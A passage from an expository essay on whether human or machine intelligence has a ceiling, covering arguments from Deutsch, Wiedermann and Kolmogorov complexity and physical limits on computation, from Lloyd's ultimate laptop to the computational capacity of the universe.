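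Redden replies to the original paper that a limit on what a theory can prove does not limit what a process can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. People have built universal computers out of patterns in this game, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. A laptop can still run the game, because each step only requires counting neighbours. A simulation of the universe would fail only if getting from one moment to the next required answering an undecidable question.

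Faizal and colleagues don't show that it does. They cite real undecidability results in physics, such as the one about whether a material has a spectral gap, which is a minimum energy needed to disturb it from its lowest state. But that result applies to idealised materials of infinite size. For a finite sample described by finitely many quantum states, a computer could calculate the gap to any desired accuracy, given enough time. They also assert, without deriving it, that the internal states of black holes correspond to unprovable sentences.

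Even if these arguments succeeded completely, they would not change how people compare with machines, because if nature contains something that no algorithm captures, computers and brains are both made of it.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues for a version of the ceiling claim. Unlike Penrose, he thinks that minds are computers, and he concludes from this that no mind could be qualitatively beyond ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain.

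The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, much as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory could supply it, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers that claim no better than believing in the supernatural.

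In *David Deutsch* (2022), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch says that the brain's hardware can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that any technology that makes a machine think faster could make people think faster too. He then considers whether some thoughts need special hardware. Suppose that a person is born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. That part exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it and give the person the missing ability. A brain with the right additions could therefore think any thought that any other physical system can think.

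This is a serious argument for claim (b), that nothing exceeds human minds in kind. It does not support claim (c), about degree, as Deutsch himself says. People could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, in the age of the universe. Deutsch also doesn't think that machines must stay below people. He guesses that every true AI would be a person, with the same range as any other person. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the solution, Deutsch would count that as convincing evidence of general intelligence.

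Deutsch's argument about hardware proves less than it appears to, because universality is easy to achieve. A laptop is universal in the same limited sense. Deutsch even tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone changed it neuron by neuron. Apes don't understand quantum theory, so the difference must lie in the software. Universality lets a computer run whatever program someone gives it, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will come up with the explanation they want, even if their brain could run it once it existed.

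Patel's objections are about this software. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and he asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says they could have, unless they had brain damage. He thinks they lack the culture and interests for it, just as an acquaintance of his will never learn Mandarin because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Patel replies that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch suggests that the twins may share some trait that affects how adults treat them, without the adults realizing it. Patel also describes a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. He sees this as a limited form of creativity, which would mean that human creativity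 might be limited too. Deutsch attributes the cat's success to a sophisticated program in its genes.

Together, these answers make the theory hard to test, though none is absurd. Deutsch can always attribute a person's failure to understand something to a lack of motivation or background, and he can attribute an animal's success to its genes.

The charge of supernaturalism also fails, because a theory that people could never grasp might be clear to some other mind, and it would then have an explanation, though not one that people could understand. Deutsch would answer that people could add hardware until they grasped it too. But if a person connects their brain to a computer the size of a city, and the combined system understands the theory, it is not obvious that a *human* mind has understood it. Either every such system counts as human, which makes claim (b) true more or less by definition,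 or something has surpassed human minds.

### A proof too long to read

Gödel's method gives an exact example of what a limit on time can do to understanding. Take the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let S be the sentence:

> There is no proof of S from these axioms that is shorter than a trillion symbols.

Suppose S had a proof of fewer than a trillion symbols. S would then be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. Assuming the axioms prove only truths, there is no such proof, so S is true. The axioms can also prove S, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than a trillion symbols, and a proof could check each one and show that none is a proof of S. The shortest proof of S is therefore at least a trillion symbols long.

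A person who reads ten symbols a second without ever sleeping would need about 3,200 years to read a trillion symbols. In a life of 80 years, that person could read about one fortieth of them. A machine that reads a billion symbols a second would read them all in about 17 minutes.

Deutsch answers that nobody needs to read the long proof. The short argument above already shows that S is true, using an extra assumption that the axioms cannot prove. Good explanations often replace enormous calculations in this way, and this is a large part of understanding something.

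But people cannot count on finding a shortcut. Adding the extra assumption to the axioms produces a stronger system, which has its own sentence like S. Also, no computable formula can use the length of a provable statement to give a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one did, a machine could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every candidate up to that length, and could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So in any fixed system of this kind, some fairly short statements have proofs, but only ones far too long for anyone to read.

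By Deutsch's standard, a mind that could hold a trillion-symbol argument in view at once would exceed a human mind only in degree. People could still check any single line of the argument, just as a five-year-old could carry out each logical operation in a computer chip without knowing what the chip was doing. Claim (b) holds here only because it includes the words "given enough time", and the 3,200 years needed is far longer than a human life.

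### Wiedermann's hierarchy of problems

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann offered a more formal argument in 2012. It uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how far they are from being computable. These are its lowest levels:

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | A calculation settles it. | Does this program stop within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ (sigma-one) | Is there an x with a property that one can check? | Does this program ever stop? (Is there a number of steps x after which it has stopped?) |
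| Σ₂ (sigma-two) | Is there an x such that *every* y has a property that one can check? | Does this program stop on only finitely many inputs? (Is there an x such that, on every input larger than x, it is still running after any number of steps?) |

In the Σ₁ example, a computer can run the program and will eventually confirm the answer if it is "yes", but if the answer is "no", the computer may run forever without showing this. At Σ₂, just running the program may not establish either answer.

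Wiedermann models minds as Turing machines that never finish, keep exchanging information with their surroundings, and can receive "advice", meaning extra information from outside that need not be computable. With the right advice, such a machine could solve the halting problem. The advice would be the program that runs longest before stopping, out of all programs of a given length that do stop. To test another program of that length, the machine runs both, and if the tested program is still running when the advice program stops, it will never stop. In this model there are infinitely many levels of cognitive power, including levels above the human one. Wiedermann acknowledges that there is no known way to obtain the advice, and the proof shows only that the necessary information exists.

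He then proposes, as a thesis, that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ₂. He supports this partly with a model of a mind that switches between two verdicts. Its states are red for "no" and green for "yes", and its verdict is the colour on which it settles. To judge whether a program stops, it stays red while the program runs and turns green if the program stops. It always settles on the right colour, but while it is red nobody can tell whether it has settled. Machines of this type recognise exactly the Σ₂ problems.

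The last part of the argument is that more computing power would not help anyone climb the hierarchy. Among two-symbol Turing machines with five states that eventually stop, the longest-running one takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one runs for more than 10^2879 steps before it stops. As states are added, the maximum running time eventually grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power could not keep up. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises the conclusion that future machines will solve the problems people can solve, only much faster and more reliably, and will still be subject to the limits of computability.

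That conclusion is close to claim (b) and contradicts claim (c). It depends heavily on Wiedermann's definition of superintelligence as the ability to solve problems that human minds could not solve even in principle, which excludes a machine that is merely faster than people.

The Σ₂ bound also does not show how people compare with machines, because it is only an upper bound on human ability, and a pocket calculator falls below it too.

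### Can a program make something more complex than itself?

The three arguments so far compare finished minds, while a fourth concerns how one mind could produce another. Yampolskiy briefly mentions that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. If intelligence is a form of complexity, it seems to follow that a program can never write a program more intelligent than itself, and perhaps that people cannot either.

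The measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, in bits. Write K(y) for the complexity of y. If a program p runs without any input and outputs y, then

K(y) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a small constant. The proof is short. One way to produce y is to write the shortest description of p and add the instruction "run this program". That takes K(p) + c bits, and the shortest way to produce y cannot be longer.

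The same reasoning applies to a program that repeatedly rewrites itself. The nth version can be computed from the first version and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. After a million rewrites, the program's complexity can have grown by at most about 20 bits, plus a constant. Yampolskiy cites a proof of this kind by Matt Mahoney and takes it to imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

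The mathematics is correct, but complexity is a poor measure of skill. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search could be a page long, so its complexity is tiny. The complete table of perfect moves it could print would be too large for any library, but its complexity is also tiny. An average player's habits and recurring mistakes might well take more bits to describe. AIXI, an idealised agent that would need unlimited computing power, also has a very short definition.

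These programs are short because Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time. The perfect chess program would not finish its first move in any reasonable time. A program that learns by playing against itself does much of its computation in advance and produces a much faster player. By the inequality, the trained player is hardly more complex than the training program and any random numbers it used, taken together, yet it wins games that the untrained version would lose.

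An even simpler program prints every string of bits in order, beginning with the shortest. It eventually prints the code of every AI system that anyone could write. It does not identify those strings, but a program that also tested each string and stopped at the first good one would be longer only by the length of the test. The obstacle is again time, because there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits and nobody could test more than a negligible fraction of them.

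The inequality also assumes that the program receives no data. If p has access to data d, it becomes

K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c,

and the data can matter far more than the program. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of them one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. A terabyte of text holds up to 8 trillion. An adult knows a great many things that were not in the genome, and a machine that learns from text or experiments can likewise end up with much more information than its programmers put into the code.

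Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction, which has a similar weakness. It supposes that a program cannot solve a certain problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. Because the rewriting was part of how the program reached the solution, the original program could already solve the problem, which contradicts the supposition. But by this definition of "can", a newborn baby can already do calculus, since it may grow up to learn it. A program cannot exceed what it will eventually become, but this does not limit how capable it can become.

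Yampolskiy remarks that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. This suggests a more practical difficulty, that a system may be too complicated to understand itself and may become harder to understand as it improves. This could slow self-improvement considerably but need not stop it, because trial and error can improve a system that nobody understands, which is how evolution produced the human brain.

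The Kolmogorov inequality does not include time or memory, and Deutsch and Wiedermann both set them aside when they compare minds in principle. Physics limits both quantities, and physicists can calculate the limits for a computer of known mass and size.

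## Physical limits on a computer of given mass and size

The mathematician Hans Bremermann (1962) conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He counted a bit as processed when it had passed along a channel inside the system, and he included the power supply in the mass.

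Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, reconstructs Bremermann's reasoning. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the most energy that a mass m can supply. Quantum mechanics relates energy to time through Planck's constant h (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), and Bremermann took h/E as the shortest time in which a system of energy E could process one bit. The maximum rate is therefore mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second for a gram. A computer with the mass of the Earth would reach about 10^75 bits per second. Bremermann pointed out that even this number is small compared with the number of black-and-white patterns on a 100 by 100 grid, which is about 10^3010.

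His derivation relied on a doubtful reading of the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Energy limits how fast a system can change. The relation does not imply that measuring an energy precisely takes a long time, although people often read it that way.

### How fast a system can change

Two quantum states are *distinguishable* (physicists say orthogonal) if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty, as it can the 0 and 1 of a bit. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system needs at least a time

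t = πħ / 2E

to get from one state to a distinguishable one. Here ħ is h divided by 2π, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest level it can have. Ng's *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a compact version of the proof:

1. Any quantum state is a combination of energy levels E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, each with some probability. Set the lowest level to zero, so that the average over the levels is E.
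2. As time passes, each part of the combination turns like the hand of a clock, and parts with more energy turn faster. After a time t, the part at level Eₙ has turned through the angle Eₙt/ħ.
3. The new state is distinguishable from the old one only when the average cosine of these angles and their average sine are both zero.
4. For every angle x from zero upwards, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging this over the levels gives: average cosine ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + average sine).
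5. Setting both averages to zero leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t is at least πħ/2E.

A single quantum bit, or qubit, can reach the limit. If it has two energy levels, 0 and 2E, with equal probability, its average energy is E. After a time πħ/2E, the phase of the upper part has made exactly half a turn and the phase of the lower part has not changed. The cosines of these phases are −1 and 1, so their average is zero and the bit has flipped.

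Few systems can change as fast as the Margolus-Levitin limit allows. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all those that can. A system with enough noise to give each of its possible states some probability always takes longer than the minimum time, πħ/2E.

### The ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop. If every operation moves part of the computer to a distinguishable state, a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. That is about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) still gives this figure as the limit.

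For one kilogram the calculation is short:

- E = mc² = 1 × (2.998 × 10^8)² = 8.99 × 10^16 joules
- 2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 ops per second

This is four times what Bremermann's formula gives for the same mass. Dividing the work among many parts does not raise the total. If a million logic gates share the energy equally, each runs at a millionth of the speed that a single gate would reach with all of it.

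Ordinary laptops are far slower because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it is not used for computing, and because they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. This redundancy makes them reliable and possible to manufacture, but the laws of physics do not require it. Quantum computers that use one atomic nucleus per bit avoid this redundancy, and they flip each bit as fast as the energy of its interaction with the magnetic field allows.

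The formula depends only on energy, so a 1.4-kilogram human brain and a stone of the same mass have the same limit, 7.6 × 10^50 operations per second. No brain or machine comes close to this limit.

### How much a kilogram can remember

A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so it can store S/(k ln 2) bits. Finding the largest memory that fits in a litre therefore means finding the largest entropy a litre can hold.

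An exact answer would require a complete theory of matter and gravity. Lloyd's estimate imagines the whole kilogram turned into light, which fills the litre as thermal radiation. Two standard formulas then connect energy, volume V, temperature T and entropy:

E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15ħ³c³  and  S = 4E / 3T

For 8.99 × 10^16 joules in 0.001 cubic metres, the first formula gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. The second gives an entropy of 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which is 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle would raise this figure slowly, since 10,000 times as many kinds would give only ten times as many bits.

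The calculation uses temperature to count the available states. A working computer is in one definite state at a time and has no entropy, although from the outside it would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had derived a more general limit in 1981. The most information that fits in a sphere of radius R with energy E, whatever it consists of, is

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits.

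A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so for one kilogram the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. This is roughly 11 orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate. The two are consistent because the bound is a maximum for any physical system, while Lloyd counted the states of hot light, which falls far short of that maximum.

Bekenstein's limit depends on radius, so a kilogram of matter can store less information when it is compressed into a smaller space. The same energy then goes into fewer particles, each with more energy, and there are fewer ways to arrange them. The maximum computing speed does not change, because it depends only on the energy.

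### Signals inside the computer

Each bit in the ultimate laptop can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine's ten-centimetre width, long enough for each bit to flip more than eight billion times. Each side can therefore do billions of steps before a result arrives from the other. The machine suits problems that split into many independent parts, but is of little use for a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

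Compressing the computer shortens the distance its signals travel, but a kilogram squeezed to a radius of 2Gm/c², where G is the gravitational constant, becomes a black hole and can be compressed no further. That radius is 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. By the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, the computer would hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 4,800 terabytes, and here the Bekenstein bound gives exactly the same number. It would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 ops per second. Each bit would flip on average once every 7 × 10^-35 seconds, and light could travel round the hole in about a fifth of that time. Every bit could therefore respond to every other between flips, which is what Lloyd means by calling the black hole a serial computer.

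| One kilogram as | Bits | Ops per second | Flips per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 | 10^15 |
| Light filling one litre | 2 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| A black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

The rows are easy to mix up. *The Search for Technosignatures* gives 10^17 bits as the most that a kilogram of any material can store, but this is approximately the figure for a kilogram compressed into a black hole. The same kilogram spread over a litre could store about 10^14 times as much.

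Gorelik used the same two facts, the speed of light and gravitational collapse, to propose a replacement for Bremermann's limit. In a serial processor, a step can't be shorter than the time a signal takes to cross the machine. A heavier processor has more energy, but it also has to be larger to avoid becoming a black hole. The fastest possible serial processor weighs about 50 micrograms and performs about 10^43 steps per second. A parallel machine can exceed this rate in total, as the table shows.

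A machine's size also limits the total number of operations it can perform per second. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* (2006) derives this limit from the Margolus-Levitin theorem and a criterion for gravitational collapse. The maximum rate grows in proportion to the machine's width rather than its volume. For a machine ten centimetres wide, it is about 10^76 operations per second. A faster machine of that width would have to contain energy equivalent to more than the mass of five or six Earths, and would collapse under its own gravity.

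### Whether a black hole could run a program

A black hole gives off Hawking radiation until it evaporates. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for some 10^32 operations. Physicists once thought that the information in whatever fell in was lost. If the radiation carries that information out in scrambled form, someone could in principle write a program into the matter that forms the hole and read the result from the radiation.

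In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) return to this idea and find serious obstacles. A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, so one as heavy as the Sun would last about 10^67 years. By their formula, a black hole could weigh no more than about 300,000 tonnes if it were to evaporate within an 80-year human life. The radiation appears completely random until the black hole is halfway through its life, and turning it into an answer may be an extremely hard computation.

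Errors are a further obstacle because the number of operations a black hole performs in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, while the number of bits it can hold grows only with the square. At any fixed error rate, however small, a large enough black hole therefore makes more errors than it has room to record. For a one-kilogram black hole, the tolerable rate is very roughly one error in 10^15 operations. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that correcting errors looks physically intractable even for very small black holes, and they find it hard to imagine how anyone could program one.

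### What the ultimate laptop leaves out

Errors also limit the one-litre laptop. A computer that corrects a mistake has to store the information about it or, once its memory is full, release that information as heat. The Landauer limit gives the minimum heat released for each bit. Light at 590 million kelvin, leaving through the six faces of a ten-centimetre cube, can carry off about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so it can tolerate about one error in ten billion operations.

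This treats each error as one bit. Reilly and Lloyd count more bits per error because the computer must also identify which operation failed. An error rate of ε adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per operation, which tightens the requirement to roughly one error in 300 billion operations.

Even if the laptop met this requirement, it would radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. At that rate it would lose the energy equivalent of its mass about every 0.2 nanoseconds, and an outside source would have to replace that energy just as quickly. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

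The calculation also assumes that someone can convert a kilogram of matter entirely into energy and still control it through each step of a program. Nuclear explosions release a small part of that energy without such control, and designers of quantum computers choose low energies and temperatures because they make control easier. Lloyd wrote that it is an open question whether computation is possible at all under such extreme conditions, and that designers may never reach the limits, however ingenious they are.

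A computer made of ordinary matter would avoid the explosion. He estimates that storing a bit on each nucleus and using the normal electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would give 10^40 operations per second on 10^25 bits. Copying the memory out through a channel of 10^12 bits per second would still take more than 300,000 years.

### Does every op need a distinguishable state?

Lloyd's limit applies the theorem, which concerns the time a system needs to reach a distinguishable state, to computational operations. This step is an assumption, which *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) describes as a conjecture about a loosely defined rate of computation.

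The assumption is sound for conventional computers. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, point out that each step takes one definite string of bits to another, and different strings are distinguishable. They also show that a computer gains little speed by using states that are only nearly distinguishable. Accepting a 1% chance of mistaking the new state for the old one reduces the time needed by at most about 12%. But a quantum computer can also use gates that change its state very slightly, and they know of no useful limit for these gates.

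Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s. It has to name a number, either 0 or 2, that is *not* the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 4. A conventional machine keeps a running count and flips at least one bit for every 1. Sinitsyn's machine is a single spinning particle that turns by 90 degrees for every 1:

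- After eight 1s it has made two full turns and points the way it started. A measurement shows this with certainty, and the machine correctly answers "not 2".
- After ten 1s it points the opposite way, which is also certain, and the machine answers "not 0".
- After nine 1s it points sideways. The measurement comes out at random, but both answers are correct, because the remainder is 1.

A full flip is 180 degrees, so each step here takes half as long as a flip at the same energy. If the problem uses division by 2,000 instead of 4, each step is a thousandth of a flip. The trick works because this problem, unlike most, never requires the machine to distinguish neighbouring positions.

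A more general challenge comes from Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*. Jordan shows how to run any quantum program of G gates while passing through only about three distinguishable states, however large G is. The method works as follows:

1. The machine has a clock made of qubits. Each clock reading goes with the state of the data after that many gates.
2. The program gets a long stretch of gates that do nothing at the beginning, and another at the end.
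3. The clock starts in a combination of about G readings at once, all within the first stretch. Every one of them goes with the untouched input.
4. This broad packet of readings slides along the clock like a wave. When it moves by one reading, it still overlaps almost completely with where it was, so the state of the machine barely changes.
5. When the packet reaches the final stretch, every reading in it goes with the finished output.

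The timing of any single gate is very uncertain, but the order of the gates is not, because their timings all shift together. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit the speed of computation, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats the point.

In Jordan's first version, a program a thousand times longer runs its gates a thousand times more slowly and uses a millionth of the energy, so the ratio of speed to energy grows without limit while the machine itself gets slower. Making it fast at a fixed energy would require stronger forces between its parts as the program grew, and Jordan leaves open whether this can be avoided. The simplest clock also needs more qubits than the program has gates, and nobody has shown that the scheme can withstand noise. Sinitsyn doubts the comparison because it is unclear whether such a machine could correct its errors without losing its energy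 advantage. Jordan has therefore found a gap in the derivation, but has not described a one-kilogram computer that exceeds 5.4 × 10^50 ops per second.

Jordan himself thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, and suggests deriving a limit from how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. If neighbouring atoms are 10^-10 metres apart, light takes 3 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between them. If each atom performed one gate operation in that time, a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 3 × 10^43 operations per second, about 3,000 times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter.

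In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, Woods (2024) examines whether a useful computer could reach the speed limit. A pendulum-like system can pass through distinguishable states without computing anything, but a computer must also load a program and carry out its gates in order. Woods proves that if the part that triggers the gates behaves classically, the gate rate grows at most with the square root of the power supplied. If that part uses special quantum states, the rate can grow almost in proportion to the power. Quadrupling the power would then nearly quadruple the speed, whereas with a classical control it would at most double it. Today's computers, including quantum ones, have classical controls. Woods describes a design that achieves the better scaling in theory, but expects useful versions to be hard to build.

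Lloyd's figure is thus a firm maximum for conventional computers and a plausible estimate for others. If it is wrong for some quantum machines, it is too low, so the error would not support a physical ceiling near the human level.

### Reilly and Lloyd's claims about AI

Reilly and Lloyd also draw conclusions about AI from these limits. They observe that training a large language model takes megawatts, while a brain with comparable performance runs on about 20 watts. They attribute this roughly 100,000-fold gap to fundamental limitations of digital designs, and conclude that the path to general intelligence is to develop new kinds of computer closer to biology rather than scaling up present ones.

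The comparison is between the power used to *train* a model and the power used to *run* a brain. It is fairer to compare the energy each needs to learn. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. A 100-day training run at two megawatts, the power their ratio implies, would use 4.8 million kilowatt-hours, or about 1,400 times as much. That is still a large gap, but people can copy the trained model as often as they like, while every human brain has to learn for itself.

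Reilly and Lloyd also say that the formula 2Et/πħ reveals an inescapable trade-off between speed and energy efficiency in AI systems. The formula does relate speed to energy, but today's chips are too far from the limit for it to matter. By their own figure, a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules for one logical operation. That much energy would permit 6 × 10^17 flips per second, about 200 million times the clock rate of an ordinary 3 GHz processor. Engineers do trade speed against energy, but because of circuit design and cooling. Also, E is the energy the system has, which it can reuse for the next operation, not energy it must use up.

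They also claim that accumulating errors will become the main constraint on AI agents that run for a long time. Their calculation is about bits that flip by accident, and the minimum energy needed to correct those is tiny when they are rare. An agent can misunderstand its instructions or lose track of a plan even on hardware that works perfectly, and the physics of error correction doesn't apply to those mistakes.

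The paper contains no experiments on AI systems, and its main conclusion about them does not follow from the physics, because an inefficient machine with a large power supply can outperform an efficient one with a small supply. The inefficiency of present AI hardware does support Reilly and Lloyd's more modest point that this hardware is far from the physical limits.

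## How much the whole universe can compute

A computer's maximum speed depends only on its energy, so the formula for a one-kilogram laptop also applies to a planet or a galaxy. In *THE COMPUTATIONAL UNIVERSE*, a talk published on the website Edge, Lloyd called the laptop calculation "too modest a venture" and described moving on to the universe as a whole.

### Operations since the big bang

The region that Lloyd counts as the universe ends at the particle horizon, the furthest distance from which light could have reached us since the big bang. If the universe's age is t, the steps are:

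1. Light travels a distance ct in that time, so the region's volume is roughly c³t³.
2. If the density of matter is ρ, the region contains an energy of about ρc² × c³t³.
3. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, the most ops it can perform per second is roughly this energy divided by ħ.
4. Expansion thins the matter out but hardly changes its total energy, so the rate stays the same. Multiplying by t gives a total of ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

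Lloyd used a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10 billion years. The formula then gives 2 × 10^119 ops, or about 10^120 at the accuracy he was aiming for.

There is also a shortcut. The universe's density is close to a critical value, at which galaxies move apart just fast enough never to fall back. A galaxy at distance R recedes at about R/t, so each kilogram of it has a kinetic energy of R²/2t². The gravity of the matter inside that distance holds each kilogram back with an energy of 4πGρR²/3. The two are equal when ρ = 3/(8πGt²), which Lloyd simplifies to 1/Gt². The total becomes

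ops ≈ t²c⁵/Għ = (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects are equally important. The total grows with the square of the age because an older universe has had more time to compute, and light has reached us from more of its matter.

With the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, t is 8.1 × 10^60 Planck times, and the shortcut gives 6.5 × 10^121 ops. The longer formula, with a matter density of 2.8 × 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, gives 2 × 10^120. The results differ because the shortcut omits a factor of about 8, and because matter makes up only about 30% of the critical density.

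Both versions put the horizon at 13.8 billion light years. Space expanded while the light was travelling, so the horizon is now 46 billion light years away, the distance used in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010). A sphere of that radius contains about 10^54 kilograms of matter, most of it dark matter. Over 13.8 billion years, that much matter could have performed about 2 × 10^122 ops.

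These factors probably explain why Lloyd's figure later rose. He told Edge that the figure was nearer 10^122, and that a factor-of-100 difference is acceptable in astrophysics. The Kurzweil Library's *The Computational Universe* (2006), which summarises a review of his book *Programming the Universe*, gives 10^122 operations on 10^92 bits.

Even this total overstates what a single machine could have computed. The light now reaching us from matter at the horizon left soon after the big bang, so nothing that matter computed later can have contributed to an answer anyone has here today. In a simplified universe that contains only matter, excluding such work reduces the total to a twentieth.

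The early universe hardly changes the result. Radiation had more energy than matter for roughly the first 50,000 years, and its energy rises without limit as one goes back towards the big bang. But the time available shrinks faster than the energy grows, so the extra energy at most doubles the ops for that period. Inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion that many cosmologists think came first, would add only 10^8 to 10^32 ops. Gravitational energy would double the total if it could be used for computation. No one knows what happened in the first instant, because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity.

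Life and technology have performed far fewer operations than the universe as a whole. Lloyd's deliberately high guess for all the computers ever built, as of 2002, was about 2 × 10^31 ops. *Natural Intelligence* estimates what living things have done by counting "bio-ops", such as making or breaking a chemical bond. It divides the solar power that photosynthesis captures by the energy of a bond, which gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second, and 10^50 to 10^52 over four billion years. The universe's total is about 70 orders of magnitude larger.

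### How much the universe can remember

Lloyd estimated the universe's memory the same way he estimated the laptop's, by imagining all the matter turned into radiation, the state with the most entropy. The number of bits is then roughly the number of ops raised to the power 3/4. That gives 10^90 bits for 10^120 ops and 3 × 10^91 bits for 10^122, close to the book's 10^92. Storing that many bits would require every degree of freedom of every particle.

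The universe can hold far more bits if gravity can also store information. The number of bits in a black hole grows with its surface area, not its volume, and the holographic principle extends this rule to every region of space. The maximum is about one bit for each square of surface with sides one Planck length (1.6 × 10^-35 metres) long. Light crosses one Planck length in one Planck time, t_P, so a region of size ct can hold about (t/t_P)² bits, which is also its number of ops.

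Each bit has flipped about 10^30 times on average since the big bang on the smaller estimate of memory, and about once on the larger one. Published figures differ slightly because people keep different factors in the calculation. *Natural Intelligence* gives 10^120 for both ops and bits, while *The Observer World* (2026) gives about 10^121 ops and 10^122 bits.

### Three readings of the number

Lloyd offers three interpretations of these totals. The part-whole argument needs only the first, that they are the most any computer could have done by now. The argument doesn't require a star to be computing anything, only that its energy could not have supported more ops than the formula allows. However, this interpretation assumes that every op needs a new distinguishable state, which Jordan's work puts in doubt for some quantum computers.

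On the second reading, the totals are the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. Lloyd considers this uncontroversial. That is true of a direct simulation, which represents every particle and follows every change, so a direct simulator inside the universe would need all of the universe's capacity. But a compressible universe might allow shortcuts. Astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit without following every molecule in the planet, and nobody has proved that an exact simulation of the universe could never save steps in a similar way.

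The third reading is that the universe itself is a computer that has performed this many ops. Lloyd told Edge that he received "hate mail" from famous scientists after publishing the idea. Under this reading, an op occurs whenever part of the universe changes by as much as a quantum computer's state changes in one logical step. This is a reasonable way to measure physical change. Whether to call that change "computation" is largely a matter of definition, and the part-whole argument holds either way.

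All three readings count *quantum* operations, which are not interchangeable with the steps of an ordinary computer. In *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, Katz and Kotler (2026) imagine that the universe is fundamentally a classical computer, with a processing element in every Planck-sized cell of space, each taking one step per Planck time. They estimate that about 2^806, or 10^243, steps since the big bang could have affected an experiment on Earth today. This is more than 120 orders of magnitude above Lloyd's total, because energy does not limit the imaginary machine.

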